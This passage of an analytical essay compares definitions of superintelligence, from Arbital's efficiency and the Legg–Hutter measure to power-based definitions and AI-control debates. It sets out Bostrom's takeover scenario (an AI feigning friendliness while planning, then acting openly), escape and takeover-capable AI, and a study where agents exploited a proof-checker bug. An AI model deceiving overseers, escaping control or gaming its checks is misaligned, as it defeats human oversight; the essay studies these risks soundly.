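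### Efficiency relative to every human and group

Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives an exact account of what it would mean to outthink humanity. Its article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to a person if it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict. An agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is almost surely superintelligent.

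An agent has *epistemic efficiency* relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of the errors in its beliefs. Suppose the agent estimates a quantity *X* as *e*, and you have information *I*. The agent is efficient relative to you if your own best estimate, once you have heard *e*, is also *e*: E[*X* | *I*, *e*] = *e*. The agent may still be wrong. Nobody expects a superintelligence to know exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun. But if you could tell that it would guess 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, it could have noticed this too and corrected for it.

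The closest familiar example is the price of a heavily traded share. If it were common knowledge that Microsoft's shares would rise 20 percent in the next six months, people would buy them now, and the price would rise until the opportunity had gone. Share prices often turn out to have been badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say beforehand, from public information, which way they are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks we should be at least as suspicious of a human who claims to know better than a superintelligence as of someone who claims to have foreseen that rise in Microsoft's price.

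An agent has *instrumental efficiency* if no human can name an available policy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chooses. Let *U* measure how well an outcome satisfies the agent's own preferences, and let π₀ be the policy we expect it to follow. If we can think of another policy π₁ for which, as far as we can see, E[*U* | π₀] < E[*U* | π₁], we should doubt that the agent will follow π₀. We can't conclude that it will follow π₁, because there may be an even better policy that we haven't thought of.

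The idea of efficiency helps rule out a common kind of bad prediction. In many films, a hostile machine announces its intentions and then sends robots to fight people one at a time. A viewer can think of a better plan in five minutes, so an efficient machine with the same goals would not act this way. Most people already face efficient machines in chess. When a strong program makes a move that looks like a blunder to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Arbital didn't extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think, who might still find a real mistake.

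Stock markets can estimate the value of companies, but no comparable mechanism exists for making choices. For example, nobody can pay a market to design a nuclear power station and be confident that no engineer could improve the design. Companies make choices, but inefficiently. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but had no way to profit by correcting it. Arbital concludes that companies, however large, are not superintelligences. Bostrom reached the same conclusion because companies are not intellects, but Arbital's argument would apply even if they were.

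Efficiency is also connected to the breadth version of the field-based definition. In a comment on Arbital's page, a reader supposes that an AI is better than humans at every task and corrects any bias it knows about. Predicting the AI's remaining errors is a task, so if a human could predict them, the AI could too, and would already have corrected them. An AI that beat every human at every intellectual task would therefore be epistemically efficient. The argument needs "every", because Bostrom's "practically every" would allow an exception for predicting its own errors. It also assumes that an AI can correct any bias it discovers, which people often cannot do.

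A more serious criticism, made in another comment, is that efficiency is sufficient for many of the things that worry people about AI but necessary for almost none of them. An AI could be far better than humans at biology and hacking but predictably bad at judging poetry. It would not be efficient, but it would still be worrying. The commenter adds that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a machine becomes smarter in every way. Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He writes in his entry on superintelligence that most alignment problems should appear well before full superintelligence. A reply on Arbital's page grants that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defends it as a compact answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something obviously foolish.

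An instrumentally efficient agent makes the best use of its options, but it can still lack power because those options may all be bad. A perfect chess player with only a king left will lose to any competent amateur who has a king and a queen. An efficient AI on a sealed computer might likewise choose the best possible escape strategy and still fail. Arbital's account is therefore a strict definition of outthinking humanity, and whether an AI that meets it could defeat humanity also depends on the AI's position.

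### The definitions of Yudkowsky and Soares and of ControlAI

Yudkowsky and Soares define two levels of AI in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on their book's website. "Superhuman" AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, although the best humans may still do better at a few tasks. "Superintelligent" AI outstrips human intelligence so vastly that individuals and "real-world groups of humans are completely unable to compete" in any practically important domain.

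The second level combines intellect and power. It starts with a margin of intelligence, but the test is whether people can compete with the AI in practically important domains, which presumably include business, politics and war. The phrase "real-world groups" means that the AI is compared with existing governments and companies, including their quarrels and delays, rather than with a humanity that cooperates perfectly. MIRI also combines intellect and power when it defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A definition concerned only with the quality of thought would be unlikely to mention military capacities.

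Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use their two terms interchangeably, although their argument depends on the difference. They call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" because they think an AI would not need to be that capable to cause human extinction. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), humanity loses in the book's fictional scenario to an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human". The AI can make many coordinated copies of itself almost at once, think much faster than people and work without breaks. If that scenario is plausible, an AI could have the ability to win that a power-based definition requires without the vast lead in intelligence that it also requires. Lawfare treats it as an open question whether even a misaligned superhuman AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

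ControlAI has shifted its description of superintelligence from intellect to power. One version of its website, *Fighting to keep humanity in control*, describes artificial superintelligence as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", which is close to Tegmark's test. On its current site, *Superintelligent AI* instead defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", without mentioning intelligence. An AI could meet this new definition without being able to defeat humanity as a whole, since an AI more powerful than any single nation could still lose to several of them in alliance.

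The group's draft law for the United Kingdom, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, goes furthest in this direction. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police in their work. Nothing in this requires the system to be better than anyone at mathematics, or indeed at thinking. (The Sanders–Casar bill in the United States mentions surpassing human intelligence, but has a similar clause about the capacity to overthrow human governments, as Gizmodo reports.)

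The verbs in the British bill vary widely in strength. Neutralising an army would be an enormous achievement, whereas clever criminals circumvent the police every day. The requirement of serious damage to national security makes the definition stricter, but a specialised hacking system might still meet it. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Breaking into an agency's computers is much less than overpowering the agency, but a system with one outstanding skill could fall within the bill's wording while remaining far short of what Tegmark describes.

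Nobody can safely test whether an AI could overpower the armed forces, so the bill lists "precursor" skills that suggest a system is getting close: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it independently, with people contributing little more than money, access or physical labor. This is a sensible way to apply a power-based definition, because each skill is easier to assess than the ability to defeat an army. But somebody still has to judge how much of each skill, in combination, would be enough to win.

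### Arnold's "overwhelming superintelligence"

Raymond Arnold, a writer on AI risk, has proposed giving up the plain word "superintelligence" for this purpose. Some people had been using it for AI overwhelmingly smarter than humanity, and others for AI that is extremely good at some coding tasks but loses focus or fails to generalise. Arnold expects most of the systems people will want to discuss to be somewhat general, somewhat superintelligent and somewhat aligned, so the word will keep drifting towards them. He suggests that anyone who wants to protect a precise concept give it a name too clumsy for casual conversation, because otherwise they will spend their time correcting other people's usage.

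He uses his own term, "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI that is vastly more capable than humanity as a whole. He worries most about this kind of AI and about AI that could quickly turn itself into it. An overwhelming superintelligence could outthink humanity strategically. It would also pursue its aims so effectively that a slight mismatch with human aims would have extreme results. If a weak AI cares a little too much about one thing, people can tolerate the consequences or fix them, but they could do neither with an overwhelming superintelligence.

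Arnold contrasts this with "careful moderate superintelligence", in which people run many controlled systems, none of them threatening by itself, and give them plenty of room to act. He thinks it is possible to build an AI smarter than any individual human without everyone dying, but he doesn't regard this arrangement as safe. The systems might eventually produce an overwhelming one. They might also remain useful and do nothing openly hostile while steering events to gain a little more power each year.

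Another participant in the discussion objected to giving up the word so quickly. They argued that Bostrom's definition is well established, and that hardly anyone used to call a machine superintelligent for beating most people at a few tasks, since a pocket calculator would then qualify. They wanted careful writers to keep the word's original meaning and invent another word, such as "hyperintelligence", for anything stronger. The participant is right about the history, but Bostrom compared the machine with individual humans, so restoring his meaning would still leave Arnold without a word for AI that exceeds humanity as a whole. Arnold's prediction about drift has also held up well, as Musk's reaction to the Riemann proof shows.

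### Shlegeris's objection and "takeover-capable AI"

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the new name. He argued that an AI doesn't need to be qualitatively smarter than humanity to overwhelm it, and that whether it can do so depends partly on people's countermeasures. "Overwhelmingly" therefore shouldn't modify "superintelligent", because the ability to overwhelm humanity depends on the world as well as the AI and isn't a level of intelligence.

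Suppose two countries run copies of the same model. The first gives its copies unsupervised access to power stations and laboratories that make DNA to order. The second monitors its copies, screens orders for dangerous DNA and keeps its power stations off the internet. The model might be able to overwhelm the first country but not the second, even though it is equally intelligent in both. One could write the condition for overwhelming a country as *C*(*a*, *r*) > *D*, where *a* is the AI's ability, *r* is the resources it starts with or can get, *C* is the strength these give it, and *D* is the strength of the country's defences. The ability an AI needs to overwhelm a country therefore depends on *r* and *D*.

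Arnold replied that this was more an advantage than a flaw. People want to avoid being overwhelmed by an unfriendly AI, which they can do either by not building AI above a certain power or by making civilisation more robust. A term that covers both directs attention to the actual danger. He agreed that the term's boundary was fuzzy, but thought that the reality was fuzzy too.

Shlegeris answered that anyone who wants to reduce the risk has to know which situation they are in. He thinks that above some level of capability, controlling an AI is basically hopeless, whatever precautions people take. Below that level, an AI may still pose a substantial risk of takeover, but better defences can prevent one. Using the same word for both situations could lead people to neglect defences that would work or trust ones that wouldn't.

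At this point Arnold partly withdrew his wording. He said he had meant an AI so intelligent that humanity would have to change by a similar order of magnitude to withstand it, perhaps by enhancing human intelligence or by using carefully controlled AIs to guard the whole planet. This revised definition is close to Shlegeris's hopeless level. It still mentions the world's defences, but only to exclude any that people are likely to have soon.

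Arnold and Shlegeris also disagreed about how to classify AI that isn't overwhelming but could build AI that is. Arnold had put both kinds under one heading. Shlegeris wanted to separate them because they call for different responses. People can still try to stop a controllable AI from building an uncontrollable successor. He thought moderately superintelligent systems could very likely build one within months or years if they were given, or could steal, the necessary resources, but he didn't think it obvious that they could do so with very few resources. If they couldn't, access to computing power would be one of the most important things to guard.

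Shlegeris has the stronger argument about the word. Arnold is right that the danger depends on both the AI and humanity's defences, but that is a reason to leave "intelligence" out of the name. Otherwise a government could make an AI less superintelligent just by improving those defences. The same objection applies to every definition based on the ability to win, including ControlAI's. Such definitions can still be useful, but they need to specify the defences they assume and the AI's starting position, just as doctors need to specify the patients for whom a dose of a drug is lethal.

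Another participant suggested the term "takeover-capable AI", meaning AI that could seize control from humanity if it tried, whatever its level of intellect. The term names what people are worried about and doesn't imply that the AI must belong to a different category of mind. Individual humans have taken over large parts of the world while being smarter than those around them in only limited ways, often by persuading one person after another that it was better to go along with them. The definition also includes an aligned system that could seize control but wouldn't try to, such as the one that serves the elected council.

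The term doesn't settle how long control has to last. An AI might disable every government on Earth and then stop working a week later because nobody was running the power stations. Another suggestion from the same discussion, "independence-gaining" AI, describes an AI that could obtain energy, hardware and whatever else its goals required without further human help, for instance by earning money online and ordering circuit boards. How capable it would have to be depends on what it starts with, since an AI that already controlled a factory would need less ingenuity than one that had to begin with a coal mine. An AI could become independent without being able to defeat anyone, but if it took over while still dependent on humans, it would have to keep some people working for it, and they would have bargaining power.

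## Superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts, and attempts to measure it

Large groups of experts often work on a single problem, and anyone can look up what they achieved. Comparing an AI with such groups sets a standard far above any individual, without requiring a guess about what eight billion people could do together.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of whatever size suits the task. Ten thousand novelists would probably write a worse novel together than the best of them would alone, so at tasks like this the AI has to beat the best individual.

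They also make the standard more concrete. The AI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, using the technology and accumulated culture of 2010, such as textbooks. It must also be perhaps ten or more times faster, which gives it about a year. Groups of this size are comparable to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. But real fields and corporations duplicate work and quarrel over credit, so this standard is higher than that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who require a superintelligence to beat the groups that actually exist.

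The standard has a fixed date because better tools make people more capable. If the experts could use any technology, the standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, they could match an AI at any task by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years of work starting in 2010 would not be enough to build one. They are probably right, but in the actual decade after 2010, a much less coordinated community of AI researchers got as far as GPT-3. The fixed date also means that an AI could beat ten thousand experts who have only 2010 tools and still lose to a small team with 2026 tools.

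Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. In chess, for example, a grandmaster can now add very little to the best programs. They reject this definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people might still add something useful to an AI that was already far better than any group working without it. Second, the name wrongly suggests that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could contribute no useful thinking, somebody would still have to direct the AI towards results that people find worthwhile.

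Nobody can test this standard directly, because that would mean taking modern tools away from tens of thousands of experts and waiting ten years. Researchers can only estimate how the experts would have done, which is easiest for problems that a whole field has already attempted.

### Beating each person and beating a group

The top level of Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework compares AI with individual humans. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced the framework in *Position*, describe an AI at this level as doing a wide range of tasks "at a level that no human can match". It may also have skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

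Suppose an AI could find better proofs than any living mathematician but could not have matched the many mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups over several decades. If it did equally well in other fields, it would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' framework but would not be superintelligent by Genewein and colleagues' definition. The two definitions differ most for work that people can divide up, like designing an aircraft, and very little for work that depends on one person's insight.

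Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark. They expected that an AI would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks at a given level, though probably not all of them, but did not specify the percentage. They also did not decide whether the humans should have tools, and suggested that it may depend on the task. For example, the right comparison for a driverless car's safety may be a driver with modern safety aids, since that is who would otherwise be driving. Genewein and colleagues settle the question of tools with their fixed date, which makes the standard more stable but less relevant to anyone choosing between an AI and a present-day team.

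*Keep the Future Human* similarly describes superintelligence as something that could perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns the comparison with groups into a statistical test. The AI and teams of experts attempt tasks, sorted into families, under the same constraints, including limits on cost. For each family, the AI's average lead divided by the standard error of that lead must reach a threshold such as 2, which corresponds to about 95 percent confidence. A superintelligence must pass in every family tested and also keep improving itself at an increasing rate.

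This test measures how sure we can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose its lead averages one point, with a standard deviation of ten points between tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 10/√100 = 1, so the ratio of lead to standard error is 1 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5, so the ratio is 2 and the AI passes with the same lead. A definition that requires a large margin, as Bostrom's does, would also need a minimum lead.

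### The Legg–Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues do not give an exact threshold because they regard intelligence as a continuous scale. They take this idea from a measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had devised almost twenty years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and make each part of it mathematical:

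Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*.

- π is the agent. It can be any rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.
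- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with the restriction that the rewards in each never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on a chosen "reference machine".
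- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit in the program halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, and Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is π, and the coins and payout rules are μ. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The measure adds up how well the player would do in this game and in every other game that a computer could run.

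The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

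Agents score higher on this measure if they can do well at a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, favours the simpler ones, and plans for the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but Genewein and colleagues treat it as the end point that ever more capable superintelligences could approach.

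Legg and Hutter did not divide an agent's score by the computing power it uses. They argued that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The standard of outperforming ten thousand experts, by contrast, requires the AI to be faster as well as better.

### A prover and a bargainer

A hypothetical world has only three environments and two agents. The Prover is excellent at finding proofs, the Bargainer is excellent at negotiating, and they are equally good at continuing simple patterns.

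| Environment | Program length *K* | Weight 2^(−*K*) | Prover's expected reward | Bargainer's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Finding proofs | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bargaining | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The Prover scores 0.8/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, which is about 0.316. The Bargainer scores 0.8/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.253, so the Prover is more intelligent.

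Now suppose that on another reference machine the program for bargaining is 3 bits long and the program for proofs is 5. Neither agent has changed, but the Prover's score falls to about 0.241 and the Bargainer's rises to about 0.319. In general, the Prover's lead is 0.7 times the weight of proofs minus 0.8 times the weight of bargaining. The Bargainer is therefore slightly ahead when the two programs are the same length, but the Prover wins if the program for proofs is even one bit shorter.

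Real differences in program length would be much greater. A few axioms and rules are enough to specify a game of finding proofs, whereas a program for bargaining has to describe the people the agent bargains with. If that took only 100 extra bits, bargaining would have about 10³⁰ times less weight than proofs, and skill at it would hardly affect the score. Occam's razor is good advice for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, but it doesn't follow that complicated environments matter less. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

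Changing the reference machine changes any program's length by at most a fixed amount, because one can add a program that translates between the machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the change could still affect how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be very large. They gave a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Weights chosen this way can bring almost any policy, however stupid, close to the maximum score and AIXI close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Nobody would choose such weights in practice, but researchers have not agreed on what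 makes a reference machine natural, and in the toy example two fairly ordinary choices reversed the order.

Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks that interest people now or will in the future. That would give bargaining the weight it deserves, but someone would have to decide which tasks interest people and how much, and the original measure was supposed to avoid such decisions.

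### Skill at gaining power as part of intelligence

The set *E* includes every computable goal, whether or not anyone would approve of it. Some environments reward an agent for proving theorems, and others for controlling territory or stopping rivals from switching it off. An agent that is bad at taking control scores lower in the second kind, so skill at gaining power is part of intelligence by definition.

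Power also helps an agent achieve goals unrelated to power. In an environment that rewards curing patients, an agent that can raise money and hire doctors will cure more of them. Agents with very different final goals therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, which researchers call instrumental convergence. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that agents close to AIXI may have a further reason to seek power. It reinterprets part of a variant of AIXI as a bonus for reaching situations where the agent has more control, because these give it more chances to discover useful strategies. This is a mathematical argument about idealised agents. Nobody can build an AIXI-like system, so nobody has observed one seeking power for this reason.

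The same set *E* also includes environments that reward cooperation or obedience. A high score therefore shows that an agent could gain power in environments that reward it, but not that it would seek power in others. The score also doesn't show that the agent could defeat humanity from its actual starting position. Each environment includes a starting position, and the measure combines cases where the agent begins with an army with cases where it begins on a sealed computer.

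### Testing performance beyond the human level

No one can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical version. The basic idea, already in the 2007 paper, is to generate environments from random programs, test the agent in each, and weight the results by the programs' length.

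Genewein and colleagues note that once an AI is better than every group of experts, there are no human solutions to compare with its own, and that designing a finite benchmark for general superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem. They consider automating the creation of tests, for example by having AI systems compete against one another or set each other problems. They also consider giving AI an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, though the results would arrive slowly and irregularly.

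An AI that is good at achieving goals may also get a high score in ways the testers didn't intend. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping the others. A score from that conference would have combined mathematical ability, which the testers wanted to measure, with skill at exploiting the checker. The Legg–Hutter measure would count the exploit as intelligence because it earns the reward.

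### Zenil's test of abstraction and prediction

In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, describes superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. His definition avoids comparisons with human solutions. The system has to be superhuman, but an AI that outperformed every research institute in the world would still not qualify if it occasionally missed a pattern.

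Zenil's reason for testing abstraction is that science consists largely of compression. Astronomers collected long lists of planetary positions and then found short laws from which anyone could recover the lists and predict new positions. His group's test, which Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, published in *Nature Communications*, asks language models to do the same on a small scale. The main version gave each model 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each of them. Correct answers fell into three classes:

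- A formula that captured some structure in the sequence earned full weight.
- A list of the positions of the ones earned a tenth of that.
- A copy of the sequence earned a hundredth.

The researchers also adjusted each class for how much the answers compressed the sequences, then added the results to get a score between 0 and 1.

The models did extremely badly. GPT-4.5 scored highest among them, at 0.042, and answered every item correctly by listing positions. Claude 3.5 found real formulas for 6 percent of the sequences and scored 0.033. Newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got every answer wrong and scored zero. The paper concludes that models can get worse at basic reasoning about patterns while improving on tests designed around humans. Scores rose considerably when the researchers used sequences of whole numbers instead, which they attributed to models remembering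 familiar sequences from their training data.

The scores hardly changed when the researchers resampled the sequences, so a few unlucky items do not explain the result. But GPT-5.2 could very likely have copied a short string of digits, which would have earned it more than zero. The newer models probably attempted real formulas and got them wrong. The researchers used the simplest possible prompt, with no worked examples, and they acknowledge that prompts can make a considerable difference. The scoring also ranks a model that copies everything above one that tries to find a pattern and fails, although copying shows no abstraction.

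A deeper problem is that some sequences have no pattern. The shortest program for a truly random string is one that prints it, so printing the string may be the best available answer even though it gets only a hundredth of the credit. The only perfect score, 1.000, went to a method developed by Zenil's group, which looks up short pieces of a sequence in a table of what very small programs produce and then joins the pieces together. The paper states that this method excels "by design", and the researchers also used it to measure complexity in the scoring. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that Zenil founded a company that applies what it calls superintelligence to healthcare. None of this makes the low scores wrong, but a program that can do little except analyse sequences is not superintelligent in Genewein's or Bostrom's sense.

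Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that a system could excel at their test while completely lacking social intelligence, common sense or goal-directed behaviour. It also seems possible for AI to do badly on the test while excelling at something else, since AI was solving decades-old mathematical problems in the months when the newest models were scoring zero. Zenil told Nautilus that some of these proofs were very creative, but argued that the systems responsible were no longer pure language models, because their developers had connected them to tools for symbolic reasoning. That may be a good point about how the systems work, but which component did the work is irrelevant to a definition based on what an AI can do.

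### Performance as the subject, groups as the opponents

The group-based and field-based definitions both concern performance. A machine on a sealed computer could meet either by producing better answers than anyone else to every problem its operators gave it.

Comparing an AI with large groups of experts brings this definition closer to the power-based one, because an AI that tried to subordinate humanity would face groups such as armies, companies and intelligence agencies. If we knew only that it could outdo the best strategist alive, we could infer little about how it would fare against a general staff with thousands of officers. We could infer much more if it could outdo tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually everything, including strategy and persuasion.

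But the experts in this comparison have the technology of 2010, while people defending themselves would use whatever they had, including other AI systems. Fixing the date makes sense for measuring an AI's capability, but predicting who would win a conflict requires knowing what tools the defenders would have.

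## Whether intellectual superiority brings power, and whether power requires it

The field-based and power-based definitions would apply to the same machines, and the choice between them would matter little, if intellectual superiority always brought power and power always required it. Either claim could be true without the other. Superior intellect might always be enough for an AI to dominate humanity, yet be only one of several ways to do so. Or every dominant AI might need superior intellect, but be unable to dominate until somebody supplied it with money or weapons.

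### Bostrom's argument from intellect to world domination

The best-known argument that intellect brings power is in Bostrom's 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a slightly larger set of mental abilities. A machine with abilities far beyond ours might therefore dominate us. It wouldn't need every ability at the start, because it could use one to acquire others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills.

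Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world:

- Intelligence amplification would let it make itself more intelligent.
- Strategising would let it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation would win it human support and help it escape human control.
- Hacking would let it steal money, hardware and infrastructure.
- Technology research would give it weapons and means of surveillance.
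- Economic productivity would earn it money to spend on the takeover.

He imagines a takeover in four stages. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then does most of the work of improving itself, which causes an intelligence explosion and may give it whatever superpowers it still lacks. Next, it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they can't resist. An AI that could carry out the last stage would have a decisive strategic advantage.

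Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if it can substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the world in that area. An AI with the hacking superpower is therefore much better at hacking than all the world's intelligence agencies and security companies put together. Unsurprisingly, an AI with six such advantages could dominate humanity. His definition of superintelligence, however, compares a machine with individual humans. Bostrom relies on self-improvement for the difficult step from outdoing the best individual to outdoing everyone combined. If self-improvement turned out to be slow, an AI could be superintelligent for years without having any superpowers.

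*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal reconstruction of the argument, includes the premise that a superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring every resource on Earth under its control. Intellectual superiority doesn't by itself include the physical means. An AI might earn them, steal them or persuade people to provide them, but people disagree about whether it would succeed.

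### The comparison with gorillas

Bostrom writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humanity would likewise depend on the actions of a superintelligent machine. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, so the comparison suggests that a large enough advantage in intelligence outweighs any other advantage.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, without a comparable gain in power. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have much larger and more complex brains than mice but don't rule over mice.

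Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, attribute human dominance to knowledge, tools and technology. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and point out that people today have vastly more of it than their distant ancestors did, with almost the same bodies and brains. In their view, people who can alter the planet's climate are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

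Technology did make the difference between us and our ancestors, but this doesn't explain why gorillas never accumulated technology of their own. Some difference in mental ability must have allowed humans to do so, though it may not have been general intelligence. One participant in the reading group suggested that humans became powerful because they got better at storing knowledge and passing it on. If so, the history of humans and gorillas gives us a reason to worry about machines that share what they learn unusually well, even if they don't think much better than we do. AI systems can already share knowledge in ways people can't, since a developer can train one model and run thousands of copies with the same knowledge.

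The comparison is also weaker because people can use AI to defend themselves against other AI, whereas gorillas could never use rifles against hunters. Gorillas also had no influence over how humans developed. Bostrom acknowledges this difference, writing that humans have the advantage of making the first move.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that when we speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a country's nuclear forces, we may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a takeover is impossible because they can't imagine how it would happen. But it doesn't show that a method exists, because some things are impossible however intelligent one is.

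### Why the cleverest people don't run the world

The most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. Physicists rarely run governments, and hardly anyone would call Stalin the most intelligent person of the twentieth century, although he was one of the most powerful. A president can send an army abroad because soldiers, officials and millions of citizens accept the office's authority to do so. Someone else couldn't give that order just by reasoning much better than the president, because nobody has granted them the authority or has any reason to trust them with it.

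The link between intelligence and income is also modest. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 review of long-term studies found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence test scores and later income, which means that differences in scores account for about 4 percent of the variation in income. The link may disappear at high incomes. In a 2023 study of Swedish men, Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues found that average scores stop rising above a certain level of pay, and that the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

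If this relationship continued in a straight line, a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be two standard deviations above average in income. If incomes followed a bell curve, that would be roughly the top 2 or 3 percent, which is enough to live comfortably but not to dominate humanity. However, nobody knows whether the line would stay straight so far beyond the range of human intelligence, and income is only a rough measure of power. A weak correlation also doesn't make intelligence unimportant. Someone with an IQ of 70 would find it extremely hard to become president, even though an extra ten points might not help an existing president much.

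The economist Garett Jones has argued that intelligence matters much more to nations than to individuals, because people in more intelligent societies tend to save more and cooperate better. Average IQ correlates strongly with national wealth, but many national averages come from small or unrepresentative samples, and wealth also raises scores because richer countries can afford better schools and food.

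Better evidence supports the idea that the benefits of a person's intellect often go to others. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, died poor in 1833, but Britain had many inventors like him and used their work to build factories, railways and an empire. A brilliant AI could be in Trevithick's position, with its owners getting most of the power from its inventions. Whether it stayed in that position would depend on how well its owners could control it.

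### Keeping capable AI away from power

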